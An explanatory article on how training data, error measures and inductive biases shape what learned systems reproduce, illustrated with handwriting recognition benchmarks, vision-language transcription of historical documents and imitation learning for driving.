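# How Training Data Limit What Learned Systems Can Reproduce

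## What does a system learn when it is trained on examples?

Machine learning means fitting a computer program's behaviour to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Engineers use it for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as reading handwriting or steering from a camera image. The resulting program depends on who produced the examples, which cases they include and what people recorded about each case. It also depends on the fitting method, because more than one pattern always fits a finite set of examples.

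The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the field its standard definition of learning in a 1997 textbook. A program learns if its performance on some class of tasks, according to a stated measure, improves with experience. Riddle's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*, list two of the book's examples. In handwriting recognition, the task is to classify handwritten words in images, the measure is the percentage classified correctly, and the experience is a database of handwritten words with given classifications. In robot driving, the task is to drive on public four-lane highways using vision sensors, the measure is the average distance travelled before an error, as judged by a human overseer, and the experience is a series of camera images paired with a human driver's steering commands.

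Both kinds of experience are records of what people did. People wrote the words and identified them, and a driver turned the steering wheel. The two examples differ in how well the experience matches the measure. The classifications in the database are the same kind of thing as the answers that the measure checks. The steering record contains the driver's commands but no entries for errors. A program can copy those commands closely on average and still leave the road.

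The *training data* are the examples engineers use to fit a system's behaviour. Each example has *features*, the recorded properties that the system may use as input. For an image of a word, these are the brightness values of its pixels. In both of Mitchell's cases, each example also has a *label*, the answer that training pushes the system to give. Fitting a system to pairs of inputs and labels is called *supervised learning*. When the label is the action a person took in the recorded situation, as with the steering commands, the method is called *behaviour cloning*. Bagnell (2015) notes that demonstrating a behaviour may be easy even when designing a system to produce it is slow and expensive. ALVINN, the driving network that Pomerleau described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned to steer a converted van from under five minutes of a human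 driver's responses.

Many training sets began as records kept for some other purpose. These are *observational data*, meaning records of what happened without anyone assigning actions or treatments by experiment. Mitchell's slides for the textbook describe 9,714 patient records, each covering a pregnancy and birth with 215 features, which were used to predict which future patients ran a high risk of an emergency caesarean section. One of the 18 rules that the program learned applies to women with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a badly positioned baby at admission, and gives them a 0.6 probability of having the operation. Of the women who fitted this description, 26 of 41 had the operation in the training data and 12 of 20 did in a separate test set. The rule therefore predicts reasonably well what doctors will do, but since nobody assigned the operations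 by experiment, a hospital cannot use it to learn how the same women would have fared without the operation.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it according to the scores they receive. In checkers, a supervised learner needs a list of board positions with the correct move for each, while a reinforcement learner can play whole games and receive only the result. It doesn't have to copy anyone's moves, but it faces what Riddle's slides call the credit assignment problem. A player can open perfectly, blunder late and lose, and the final score does not show which moves were at fault. People still shape the outcome, because somebody has to decide what earns a reward. The textbook at artint.info gives the example of a user who rewards a delivery robot without telling it what the reward is for.

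### What minimising error makes a system output

Training adjusts a system through many small corrections. In Mitchell's checkers program, the value of a board position is a weighted sum of six counts, including the number of black pieces, the number of black kings and the number of red pieces under threat. Suppose a position has three black pieces, one black king and no red pieces. Black has won, so the label is +100. If the current weights give 60, the error is 40. The program then changes each weight by a small constant, such as 0.01, times the error times the corresponding count. The weight on black pieces rises by 1.2 and the weight on black kings by 0.4, while weights on counts of zero don't change. The program's next output for this position will be closer to 100. By repeating this procedure over many positions, the program searches for the weights with the smallest total squared error.

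Which output has the smallest error depends on how error is measured, so the choice of measure changes what the system produces. Suppose 100 people label the same image of an ambiguous pen stroke, 70 as a 1 and 30 as a 7, and all 100 labels go into the training data. What should the system output when it is given that image again?

Suppose 70 people read a digit as "1" and 30 read it as "7". A system scored on accuracy, which counts matching answers, does best by always answering "1", which matches 70% of the labels. If it instead answered "1" 70% of the time and "7" 30% of the time, it would match a randomly chosen reader only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The output that maximizes accuracy therefore doesn't show that 30 people saw a 7.

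Log loss applies to systems that give a probability for each label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the label that occurred, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If people label an example "1" 70% of the time and "7" the other 30%, a system that gives probability p to "1" and the rest to "7" has an average penalty of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is smallest when 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The average penalty is then about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 1.39 for 99% confidence in "1". The best output therefore matches the frequencies with which people gave each label.

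Squared error treats the labels as numbers and penalises the square of the distance between the output and each label. If 70% of the labels are 1 and 30% are 7, the output with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8, which is not a digit anyone wrote or read. The average squared error is 7.56 for an output of 2.8, compared with 10.8 for an output of 1 and 25.2 for an output of 7.

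*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives these results for neural networks in general, assuming unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern. It also shows that the results depend heavily on how the labels are coded. If each digit has its own slot, with a one in the slot for the digit that the reader chose and zeros elsewhere, the average of the labels is 0.7 in the slot for 1 and 0.3 in the slot for 7, and squared error yields the same frequencies as log loss. Squared error produces the absurd 2.8 when the names of the digits are treated as quantities.

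Recoding helps less when the labels really are quantities. Bishop warns that the average of several correct values may not be correct, and one of the paper's demonstrations uses a robot arm. An arm with two joints can often reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, but averaging the two sets of joint angles puts the hand somewhere else. Steering angles have the same problem when some drivers would pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. Bishop addressed this with a network that outputs a whole distribution, built from several bell curves whose centres, widths and weights all depend on the input, so it can keep two good answers separate.

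Error measures also decide which of several forecasters looks best. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three ways of predicting them. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true average for each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. On squared error the statistician won easily, with 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. On absolute error, which takes the plain distance without squaring it, the pessimist came out ahead by 0.96 to 0.97, and on error relative to the forecast the optimist did best. Nothing was wrong with the statistician's knowledge. Absolute error rewards the median, the value with half the outcomes on either side, and when Gneiting let an equally well-informed forecaster aim for the median, the score improved to 0.86.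 (For the ambiguous pen stroke, the median reading is 1.)

Learning the pair 0.7 and 0.3 also requires a hundred readings of the same stroke, or one reading each of many similar strokes. Most collections keep only one label per image, which discards useful information about how people disagree. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, gathered a full distribution of human labels for every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Image classifiers of the day did not show human-like uncertainty on their own, but they did when trained on these distributions. The training also improved results on images unlike those in the training set.

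### Labels, coverage and features

Whatever the error measure, the data limit what a system learns through what the labels represent, which situations the examples include, and which features were recorded.

A label records the answer to a particular question, and the system learns to predict that answer. The hundred labels for the pen stroke record what readers took it for, which may differ from what the writer meant. If the writer meant a 7, a system that outputs "1" agrees with most readers and is wrong, and labels from another thousand similar readers would only reinforce the error. The maternity records have a similar gap, since the label is whether an emergency operation took place, which depends partly on the patient and partly on her doctors' decision. In a file of past university admissions, the label is entirely a decision. A systematic gap between a label and the quality it is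 meant to stand for is called *label bias*, and more fitting cannot remove it, because fitting brings the output closer to the label.

*Coverage* is the range of situations that occur in the training data, and how often each occurs. A record of competent driving, for example, has few images of a car already heading for the ditch. Bishop's formula for the squared error shows the effect of coverage, because it multiplies the error in each situation by how common that situation is in the data. A situation that makes up one example in ten thousand contributes one ten-thousandth of its error to the total, so getting it right barely reduces the total. A situation that never occurs contributes zero, so the total is the same whatever the system outputs there.

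A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it encounters in use. According to Riddle's slides, most theories of machine learning assume there is no such shift, but practice must often violate this assumption. For example, the checkers program is judged by the percentage of games it wins in the world tournament, but it trains by playing against itself because world champions are rarely available to teach it. Self-play can supply as many games as needed, but they may differ from the games played in the tournament.

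The recorded features set the strictest limit. A system computes its output from them, so it treats two cases that agree on every recorded feature the same way, however much they differ otherwise. Bishop splits the squared error into two parts. One depends on the network and shrinks to zero as the fit improves. The other is the spread of the labels around their average for a given input, which training cannot reduce. For the pen stroke, this second part is the 7.56 that remains at the best possible output. More examples of the same image will not reduce it, but another feature might. If the file also held the writer's other digits, and this writer always put a bar through a 7, the system could tell the two readings apart.

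Extra features can also do harm. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier finding about a network for diagnosing skin lesions. The network relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence in the training data, and it could carry information missing from the picture of the lesion, since the doctors had examined the patient. A system that minimised error on those images therefore had to use it. But when a clinic uses the program to help with a diagnosis, the doctor has not yet marked the lesion, so this evidence is missing.

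### Why examples never settle unseen cases by themselves

Even when the labels answer the right question and the data include every relevant feature, the examples alone do not determine the answer for any unseen case. Mitchell's textbook shows this with the problem of predicting whether a person will enjoy a water sport on a given day, based on a few days when they did or did not. Six features, such as sky and wind, describe each day. Sky has three possible values and the other five have two each, so there are 96 possible days. A rule is any way of sorting those days into yes and no, so there are 2^96 possible rules, or about 8 × 10^28.

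Suppose the program considers every possible rule. Each labelled day eliminates half of the remaining rules. Of the rules left, exactly half classify any given unseen day as yes and half as no. After 95 labelled days, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the last day. Riddle (1998) observes in notes on the book that a vote among the surviving rules does not help, because every vote is a tie. Riddle (1999) records the book's conclusion that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen.

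The program in Mitchell's example avoids this problem by considering far fewer rules. It assumes that the answer is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "sunny and warm". Each feature is either fixed at one value or left open, which allows 972 rules, plus one that rejects every day. With so few candidates, a handful of examples can narrow the choice considerably. But the program cannot express "sunny or cloudy", so it will never learn that rule, even if it is the correct one.

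An assumption of this kind is called an *inductive bias*, with no implication of prejudice. A learning method uses it to choose among patterns that fit the data equally well. Mitchell argued in a 1980 report that learners need such biases. Gordon and desJardins quote the report's definition of a bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than "strict consistency with the instances". Examples include favouring simple rules and expecting similar cases to have similar labels.

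Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no bias is better than another on average over all possible problems, a result that became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, give a plain version in which every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. For each problem in which an unseen case is a yes, there is another that differs only in that the case is a no, so whatever a learner answers is right in one and wrong in the other. Wolpert's result also applies to methods for choosing between learners. Cross-validation tests several learners on examples held back from training and keeps the best, but keeping the worst would do equally well on average over all problems.

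Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue that a learning method can still be justified relative to a model that expresses what the user assumes about the problem. Many standard methods need such a model each time, in addition to the data. Goldblum and colleagues object to averaging over all possible problems, because nearly all of them are patternless, like records of coin tosses, and real problems are not. They measure pattern by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of a given length can be shortened by even 20 bits, yet trained networks compressed the labels of most of the real datasets in their tests by a wide margin.

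Neural networks also seem to tend towards simple patterns even before training. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random, untrained weights favour simpler continuations of a number sequence. Networks designed for photographs did well on tables about advertising clicks and airline delays once the researchers had rearranged the tables as images. This bias towards simplicity explains much of why learning works in general, but the simpler rule can be wrong for a particular problem.

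Training data constrain what a system learns but do not determine it alone. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. This was true of every question example in training, so both rules fitted them all. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

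The researchers trained 50 models on each version of the data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets things like a model's starting weights. Every model scored 100% on new sentences of the familiar type. Their scores on the revealing sentences depended on a side task in which the models copied statements. When none of those statements had a clause between subject and verb, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. With certain mixtures of the two, the models that settled on a rule scored either 100% or 0% on the revealing sentences, and others swung back and forth during training. Two models with the same data, design and perfect test score could therefore follow opposite rules because of the seed.

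These models were tiny, with a vocabulary of 72 words, but larger models show the same pattern. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers at random in 80 different ways and resumed training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 models fell into two groups. One scored close to zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models reached at least the guessing level. With a model three times the size, 10% was enough. Resetting a few layers takes less computation than training from scratch but only approximates it, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that results depended less on chance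 when the model was larger or saw more relevant examples.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term *underspecification* for the general condition in which one training procedure can return many systems that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. They found it in production-standard systems in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect it, because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training data and the competing rules give the same answers on them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose the difference. The sentence about the unicorn who doesn't sing is such an input for the two rules of grammar.

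## What do handwriting recognisers learn from the samples they are given?

If one group of people wrote every example, a test on held-back examples cannot show how well a recogniser will read anyone else's handwriting. The US Census Bureau faced this problem in 1992, when it wanted to know whether machines could read handwritten census forms. With the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, it compared existing systems on single handprinted characters. One group of people wrote the training samples provided, and a different group wrote the test samples.

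*The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes both groups. The training samples came from 2,100 of the Bureau's permanent field workers, who returned a completed form (another 1,300 didn't). The test samples came from 500 high-school students, who filled in similar forms as a short exercise in maths and science classes. Twenty-six organisations returned results, and about half of their systems misread fewer than 5% of the test digits. The best system, from the company OCR Systems, misread 1.56%, and the next best misread 3.16%. A person who worked through the first 10,000 digits at about two a second misread 1.57%.

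Participants could train on any data. Many used the employees' samples, and all who did so thought that a better training set would have lowered their error rate. Two had evidence for this. The company AEG retrained its system on its own samples after the conference and cut its error on the students' digits from 3.4% to 2.9%. Kodak entered two versions of one system, identical except that the second had also trained on 7s with a bar through the stem, which the students wrote much more often than the employees did. This addition reduced the error from 4.7% to 4.1%.

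NIST then ran a more controlled comparison with a single program, which labelled each new digit by the stored examples closest to it. Each time, NIST trained the program on digits from 450 people and tested it on digits from other people.

| Who wrote the training digits | Error on employees' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| High-school students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

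The program trained on employees made four times as many errors on the students as on other employees. The program trained on students did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the students' digits included most of the employees' styles but not the reverse. Still, training on employees' samples gave better results on employees' digits than training on students' samples did.

Wilkinson and colleagues did not consider the difference between the writers proven. NIST had used an older program to cut the employees' forms into single characters, and that program recovered 9% fewer characters, mainly because it failed on those that touched or overlapped. If those characters were also the untidy ones, the collection made the employees' handwriting look neater than it was. The results for capital letters also differed from those for digits. Training on employees' capitals gave 14.2%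 error on employees and 19.4% on students, while training on students' capitals gave 19.3% error on employees and 16.5% on students. For both groups, error was lower when the training samples came from the same group.

### How MNIST mixed the two groups

The best-known collection of handwritten digits, MNIST (short for "modified NIST"), comes from these same forms. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that a fair comparison of learning methods should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. With employees in one set and students in the other, a bad score could reflect the change of writers as much as a bad method. LeCun and his colleagues therefore put 30,000 digits from each group into the training set and 5,000 from each into the test set, and made sure that no writer appeared in both.

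This suited their purpose, but it also removed from the test the gap that the 1992 conference had exposed. Error rates on MNIST fell from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks in 2012. Those rates are for new writers from the same mixture of groups that supplied the training samples.

The exact steps that turned the NIST forms into MNIST were later lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt them by adjusting a program until its images matched the originals almost pixel for pixel, which let them trace each digit to its writer. They found that only 48 employees wrote the employees' half of the test set. Those images are so clean that they add little to the total error, so a score on MNIST mostly reflects how well a system reads students' digits. According to the reconstruction, the students' images come first in the test file, but LeCun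 and colleagues describe the employees' images as coming first, so anyone who used their description to select the harder half would have selected the easier one.

A recogniser can also closely fit an accident in how its samples were prepared. A rounding error in the original preparation program left the average digit half a pixel off centre. The standard test digits have the same offset as the original training digits, so systems trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the test.

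MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000 and found that 25 years of tuning against the same 10,000 images had made published results look slightly too good. A network of a 1990s design had an error of 0.82% on the released images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, while the best recent model's error rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a shift in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a test set. The 1992 figures support them, since a change of writers raised the error from 1.7% to 6.8%.

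### Letters and unfamiliar digits

The NIST forms also contained handwritten letters, which MNIST left out. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) prepared them in the same format, so a digit recogniser can take them as input without any changes. A standard MNIST recogniser gives each of the ten digits a probability, and these must add up to one. Given a "k", it still answers with the digit it rates most probable. Better training on digits would not fix this, because "not a digit" is not one of the labels.

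Digits from another script show the same effect. In Kannada, a language of southern India, the signs for 3 and 7 both resemble a Western 2. *Fonts-2-Handwriting* (2019) reports that a network trained on the Western digits in MNIST labelled every Kannada 3 and 97.7% of the Kannada 7s in its test as 2s.

Discarding low-confidence answers is a remedy only if confidence tracks error, and it may not do so even on genuine digits. Wilkinson and colleagues measured how well each system's confidence scores identified its mistakes. They compared the initial fall in error as characters were rejected with the fall under perfect rejection, on a scale where random rejection would score 0% and perfect rejection 100%. OCR Systems' program, which had matched the human reader on accuracy, reached 4%. All but one of the other systems that supplied confidence scores for digits reached between 45% and 72%.

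Researchers can also train a network to have low confidence on unfamiliar images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) tested one such network on handwritten letters. Its confidence was low for most of them and highest for "i" and "l", which often look just like a 1. It was also surprisingly confident about "y", which people would seldom mistake for a digit.

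*Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) describes a more direct approach, which adds an eleventh "dustbin" label and trains it on 10,000 images of the letters A to J. The network can then label a B as dustbin instead of as a digit. But it learns the dustbin label from examples too, and training on the letters A to J does not teach it whether a Kannada 3 belongs in the dustbin or with the 2s.

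Unfamiliar ways of writing the ten digits cause a different kind of error, in which the correct label is available but the system picks another. Many people in continental Europe write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like an American 7, and put a bar through the 7 to distinguish the two. A recogniser trained on American samples has had few examples of either habit to learn from. Even within one collection, 1 and 7 are easy to confuse, as *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) notes in a discussion of Australian ballot papers. Voters there number the candidates in order of preference, so this mistake can turn a first choice into a seventh.

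The largest measured drop in accuracy comes from ARDIS, a collection of digits from historical Swedish church records. According to *A Survey of Historical Document Image Datasets* (2022), the best of several methods read 58.8% of these digits correctly after training on MNIST or on USPS, another collection of modern digits. After training on ARDIS itself, the best result was 98.6%, so the Swedish digits were legible to a recogniser trained on similar ones. *An End-to-End Approach for Recognition of Modern and Historical Handwritten Numeral Strings* (2020) attributes most of the errors to writing styles missing from the modern collections.

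Engineers can enlarge a collection by adding distorted copies of its images. LeCun and colleagues list results in which elastic distortions reduced the error of one simple network from 1.6% to 0.7%. Shifting, slanting and bending a digit produces variations that other writers might have made, but it can't add a bar through a 7. Someone has to know that this style exists and add examples of it, as Kodak did.

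### Wrong labels in the test set

A recogniser's test score measures how often it agrees with the labels, so reading a mislabelled image correctly lowers its score. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for mislabelled examples in ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used trained models to flag doubtful labels, then showed each flagged example to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

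A check of MNIST's 10,000 test images flagged 100 and confirmed 15 label errors, or 0.15%. For ten of the 15, most of the reviewers agreed on a different digit. For the other five, they either reached no majority or thought that neither suggested digit was right. A recogniser that always agreed with the majority of human readers would therefore be marked wrong on at least ten images, and the record error of 0.23% is 23 images. A gap of a few images between two such systems may reflect the labels more than reading ability.

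MNIST had the lowest error rate of the ten datasets. The rate was 5.8% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and an estimated 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The average of 3.3% is a lower bound, because reviewers checked only the examples that the models had flagged.

Mislabelling can also make the worse system score higher. The errors are mostly systematic, so a large network can learn them from the training data and repeat them in the test, where they count as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original labels of mislabelled images more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, if the share of mislabelled images had been six percentage points higher, the smaller of two related networks would have scored higher on the corrected labels, while the larger would still have scored higher on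 the original ones. Reviewers could correct these labels by looking at the images again, but a label that records a past judgement about a person can seldom be checked this way.

### Language models that read manuscripts

Since about 2023, many archives and historians have tried general-purpose *vision-language models*, which take an image and a written instruction and produce text. These models can write letters, digits or a note that a passage is illegible, rather than choosing from a list of ten labels. Their training data also include far more kinds of writing than the NIST forms did.

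Broad training data has removed most of the old trouble with unfamiliar styles in ordinary English documents. In early 2025 the US National Archives was still recruiting thousands of volunteers to type up handwritten records. Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, and *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* concluded from tests on English texts that the model read them as well as a human expert. *Gemini as Transcriber?*, an account by a user who edits historical documents, was almost as positive.

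Most systems still had trouble with handwritten and historical collections on *METATR* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, and results differed widely between models.

Language models have quickly become better at transcribing medieval English court records, but they are still unreliable. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that no language model its researchers tried in October 2023 could transcribe these Latin documents at all, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro later failed too. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three test cases acceptably, meaning that it got fewer than 30% of the words wrong, and its error rate was sometimes as low as 20%. It failed completely on other cases, and its accuracy varied when the researchers repeated the same request. A model they had trained on such records did at least as well on the three successful cases.

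More examples of the right kind still help recognisers improve. In *Introducing Text Titan II*, Prokop (2026) announced a specialised model for the transcription service Transkribus. The model was trained on more than 250 million words of print and handwriting in Latin script and, by the company's own figures, makes about 47% fewer character errors than its predecessor.

Recognisers that are not limited to a fixed list of labels can produce text that is not on the page. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a model that recognised an eighteenth-century Dutch page as a letter, could not read it, and produced "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter") as the transcription. A digit recogniser shown a "k" also produces a wrong answer, but its error is limited to one character. In *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters for an 11-character line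 in which a scribe had stretched a pen stroke to lengthen a word. That one line raised the *character error rate* for a whole collection from 18.9% to 74.3%. This rate is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text. Faulty labels also still occur with this newer method, and *CHURRO* reports that two of 50 pages examined had reference transcriptions with parts of the page missing.

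### When a model corrects what it reads

A vision-language model also uses what it has learned about which words are common when it reads handwriting. Suppose a clerk wrote "recieve", and the strokes fit that spelling 50 times as well as they fit "receive". If "receive" is 1,000 times as common in the training text, the combined odds favour "receive" by 20 to 1. Training with log loss pushes a model towards this kind of weighing, whether or not it does the calculation explicitly. This helps when a careful speller's word is smudged, but it can replace the misspelling that a historian wants to see with the standard spelling.

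Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found that models corrected misspellings when transcribing 175 mostly typewritten pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, although they had instructed the models to preserve the original spelling. The most accurate model, Qwen 3.6, corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. Another model, Surya, kept more of the original spellings but tended to transcribe unclear words as English ones, although the documents were in Spanish.

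In a more controlled test, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in English, Chinese and Korean texts and asked 15 systems to transcribe them. General-purpose models rewrote the altered text most, models specialised for transcription less, and traditional character recognition hardly at all. The alterations also increased errors in the unaltered text around them, by up to 7.3 times.

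Models are especially likely to get old and rare words wrong, because modern training text contains so few of them. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) used language models to correct the output of text recognisers, and every combination scored worse overall than the recogniser alone. One language model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) found that every model it tested made more errors on historical characters than on characters in general. Smaller handwriting models have the same weakness. The comparison model in *ExpertHTR* (2026) replaced whole words with common ones, and even the improved model had trouble with words missing from its training vocabulary, such as the street name "Peupliers" and the dialect word "carrotty".

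Models can make these errors even when they can read the digits correctly. *DiploMat* (2026) tested models on handwritten sums with one wrong digit. Given a page that reads 37 × 9 = 533, a model asked for a transcription writes 333, the correct product. Asked only for the wrong digit's position, the same model correctly reads a 5. The effect was clear on clean images but weaker on images degraded to look like scans, where seven of ten models met the researchers' criterion for it, one fewer than they had required. A teacher who used such a transcription to mark homework would miss the pupil's mistake.

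For legal files and historical manuscripts, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* recommends traditional recognition or a carefully chosen specialised model. However, on the Uruguayan pages, the best traditional system had a median character error rate of 5.7%, against 1.7% for Qwen 3.6. Qwen's average was slightly worse (11.2% against 10.2%) because it occasionally failed badly. An archive that chooses Qwen for its accuracy on a typical page still has to check names against the image. Gardella and colleagues found that a wrong name can change what a document records about a person while barely affecting the error rate.

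## What does a car learn from records of human driving?

Each steering decision changes what a car's camera records next, whereas a digit recogniser's mistake has no effect on the next image it receives. A car that copies a human driver can therefore make a small error, end up somewhere the driver never went, and have no example of what to do there.

Pomerleau addressed this problem in 1990 with ALVINN, the network that learned to steer a converted van. It was tiny by today's standards, with 960 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs. The inputs were the pixels of a camera image reduced to 30 by 32, the hidden units combined them, and the outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered towards the centre of the activity peak around the strongest output, so the program did not average a left turn and a right turn into a straight course.

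An earlier version had learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate. For the new version, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on each camera image and the driver's steering direction at that moment. After about five minutes, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour along the same road, including parts it had not been trained on. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove the van for up to half a mile, until they reached a dead end or a difficult intersection.

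### Why good driving contains no recoveries

A person who drives well stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of the drive has no images taken from half a metre too far to the left and no steering commands for getting back. Another hour of equally good driving would add thousands of similar images without filling this gap.

Pomerleau used software to add examples of recovery that the records of human driving lacked. From each camera image, the program made 14 more by shifting the view up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotating it by up to 6 degrees. It could calculate how the road would look from each displaced position because Pomerleau knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground. It labelled each copy with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The network thus learned recoveries that nobody had performed,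 but only from displacements like those in the copies, which did not include skids or oncoming cars.

If the last few minutes of training contained only straight driving, the network's adjustments to those images could also erase what it had learned about curves. The program therefore kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time, removing old examples whose steering directions were close to those of the new ones. New images of straight roads mostly replaced older images of straight roads, so the images of curves stayed in the store.

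Later systems used similar methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. ChauffeurNet trained on recorded trajectories that its developers had deliberately disturbed. DART adds noise to the expert's driving during recording, so the expert has to correct the disturbances and the record contains real recoveries.

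### Misleading cues and missing reasons

Pomerleau also trained a network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it was trained on, but swerved from one side of the road to the other when driving back. The dirt road looked much like the ground beside it, so the network had developed only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the position of the ditch. On the way back the ditch was on the left, and the weak detectors could keep the van on the road but couldn't keep it from swerving.

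The shifted and rotated copies could not prevent this, because they moved the road and the ditch together. In every copy the ditch was still on the right, and its position indicated the correct steering direction. Images from both directions of travel would have broken that link. A test on held-back images from the original direction would not have revealed the fault, for the same reason that ordinary test sentences did not separate the two grammar rules in the unicorn experiment.

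Researchers call this kind of error *causal confusion*. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang et al., 2026) describes it as relying on things that accompany an expert's action instead of the things that cause it. Suppose the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the record, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a system can reach a low error by braking whenever the light is on. When the system drives by itself, the light comes on only after the system brakes, so it may never brake at all.

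Sometimes the record doesn't include the cause of a driver's action. One driver turns left at a junction and another turns right because they have different destinations, but the camera images may be the same. A network that receives only the image has to treat the two cases alike. According to Rahmani and colleagues, a later method called Conditional Imitation Learning solved this by adding the navigation command, such as "turn left", as an input.

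### How small errors compound

A test on recorded images measures how often a system departs from the driver's choice in situations that the driver got into, but not what happens after a departure. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for how much worse the system can do than the driver.

A drive consists of T decisions, each with a penalty between 0, if nothing goes wrong, and 1. J is the expected total penalty for the drive. ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's drives. The argument has three steps.

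1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation like those in the training data. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the drive is therefore at most Tε.
2. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation that the training data do not cover. The value of ε gives no information about how well the learner does there. In the worst case, every remaining decision costs 1, which adds up to at most T.
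3. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest possible cost gives Tε × T, or T²ε.

The result is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + O(T²ε),

where the O means that the extra cost is at most a constant times T²ε. With costs capped at 1 per decision, the constant is 1.

A system that makes 20 decisions a second makes T = 1,200 decisions in a one-minute drive. If ε = 0.0001 and each mistake affected only one decision, as in reading 1,200 separate digits, the expected number of wrong decisions would be Tε = 0.12. The bound for driving is T²ε = 144, which is 1,200 times as many and equivalent to a 12% chance of getting all 1,200 decisions wrong.

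This worst case requires the mistakes to come at the very start of the drive. If they are spread evenly over the minute, the average mistake can spoil only half of it, and the same argument gives about 72. With this error rate, the bound reaches the highest possible cost, T, after 10,000 decisions, or 8 minutes and 20 seconds, so it is useless for longer drives.

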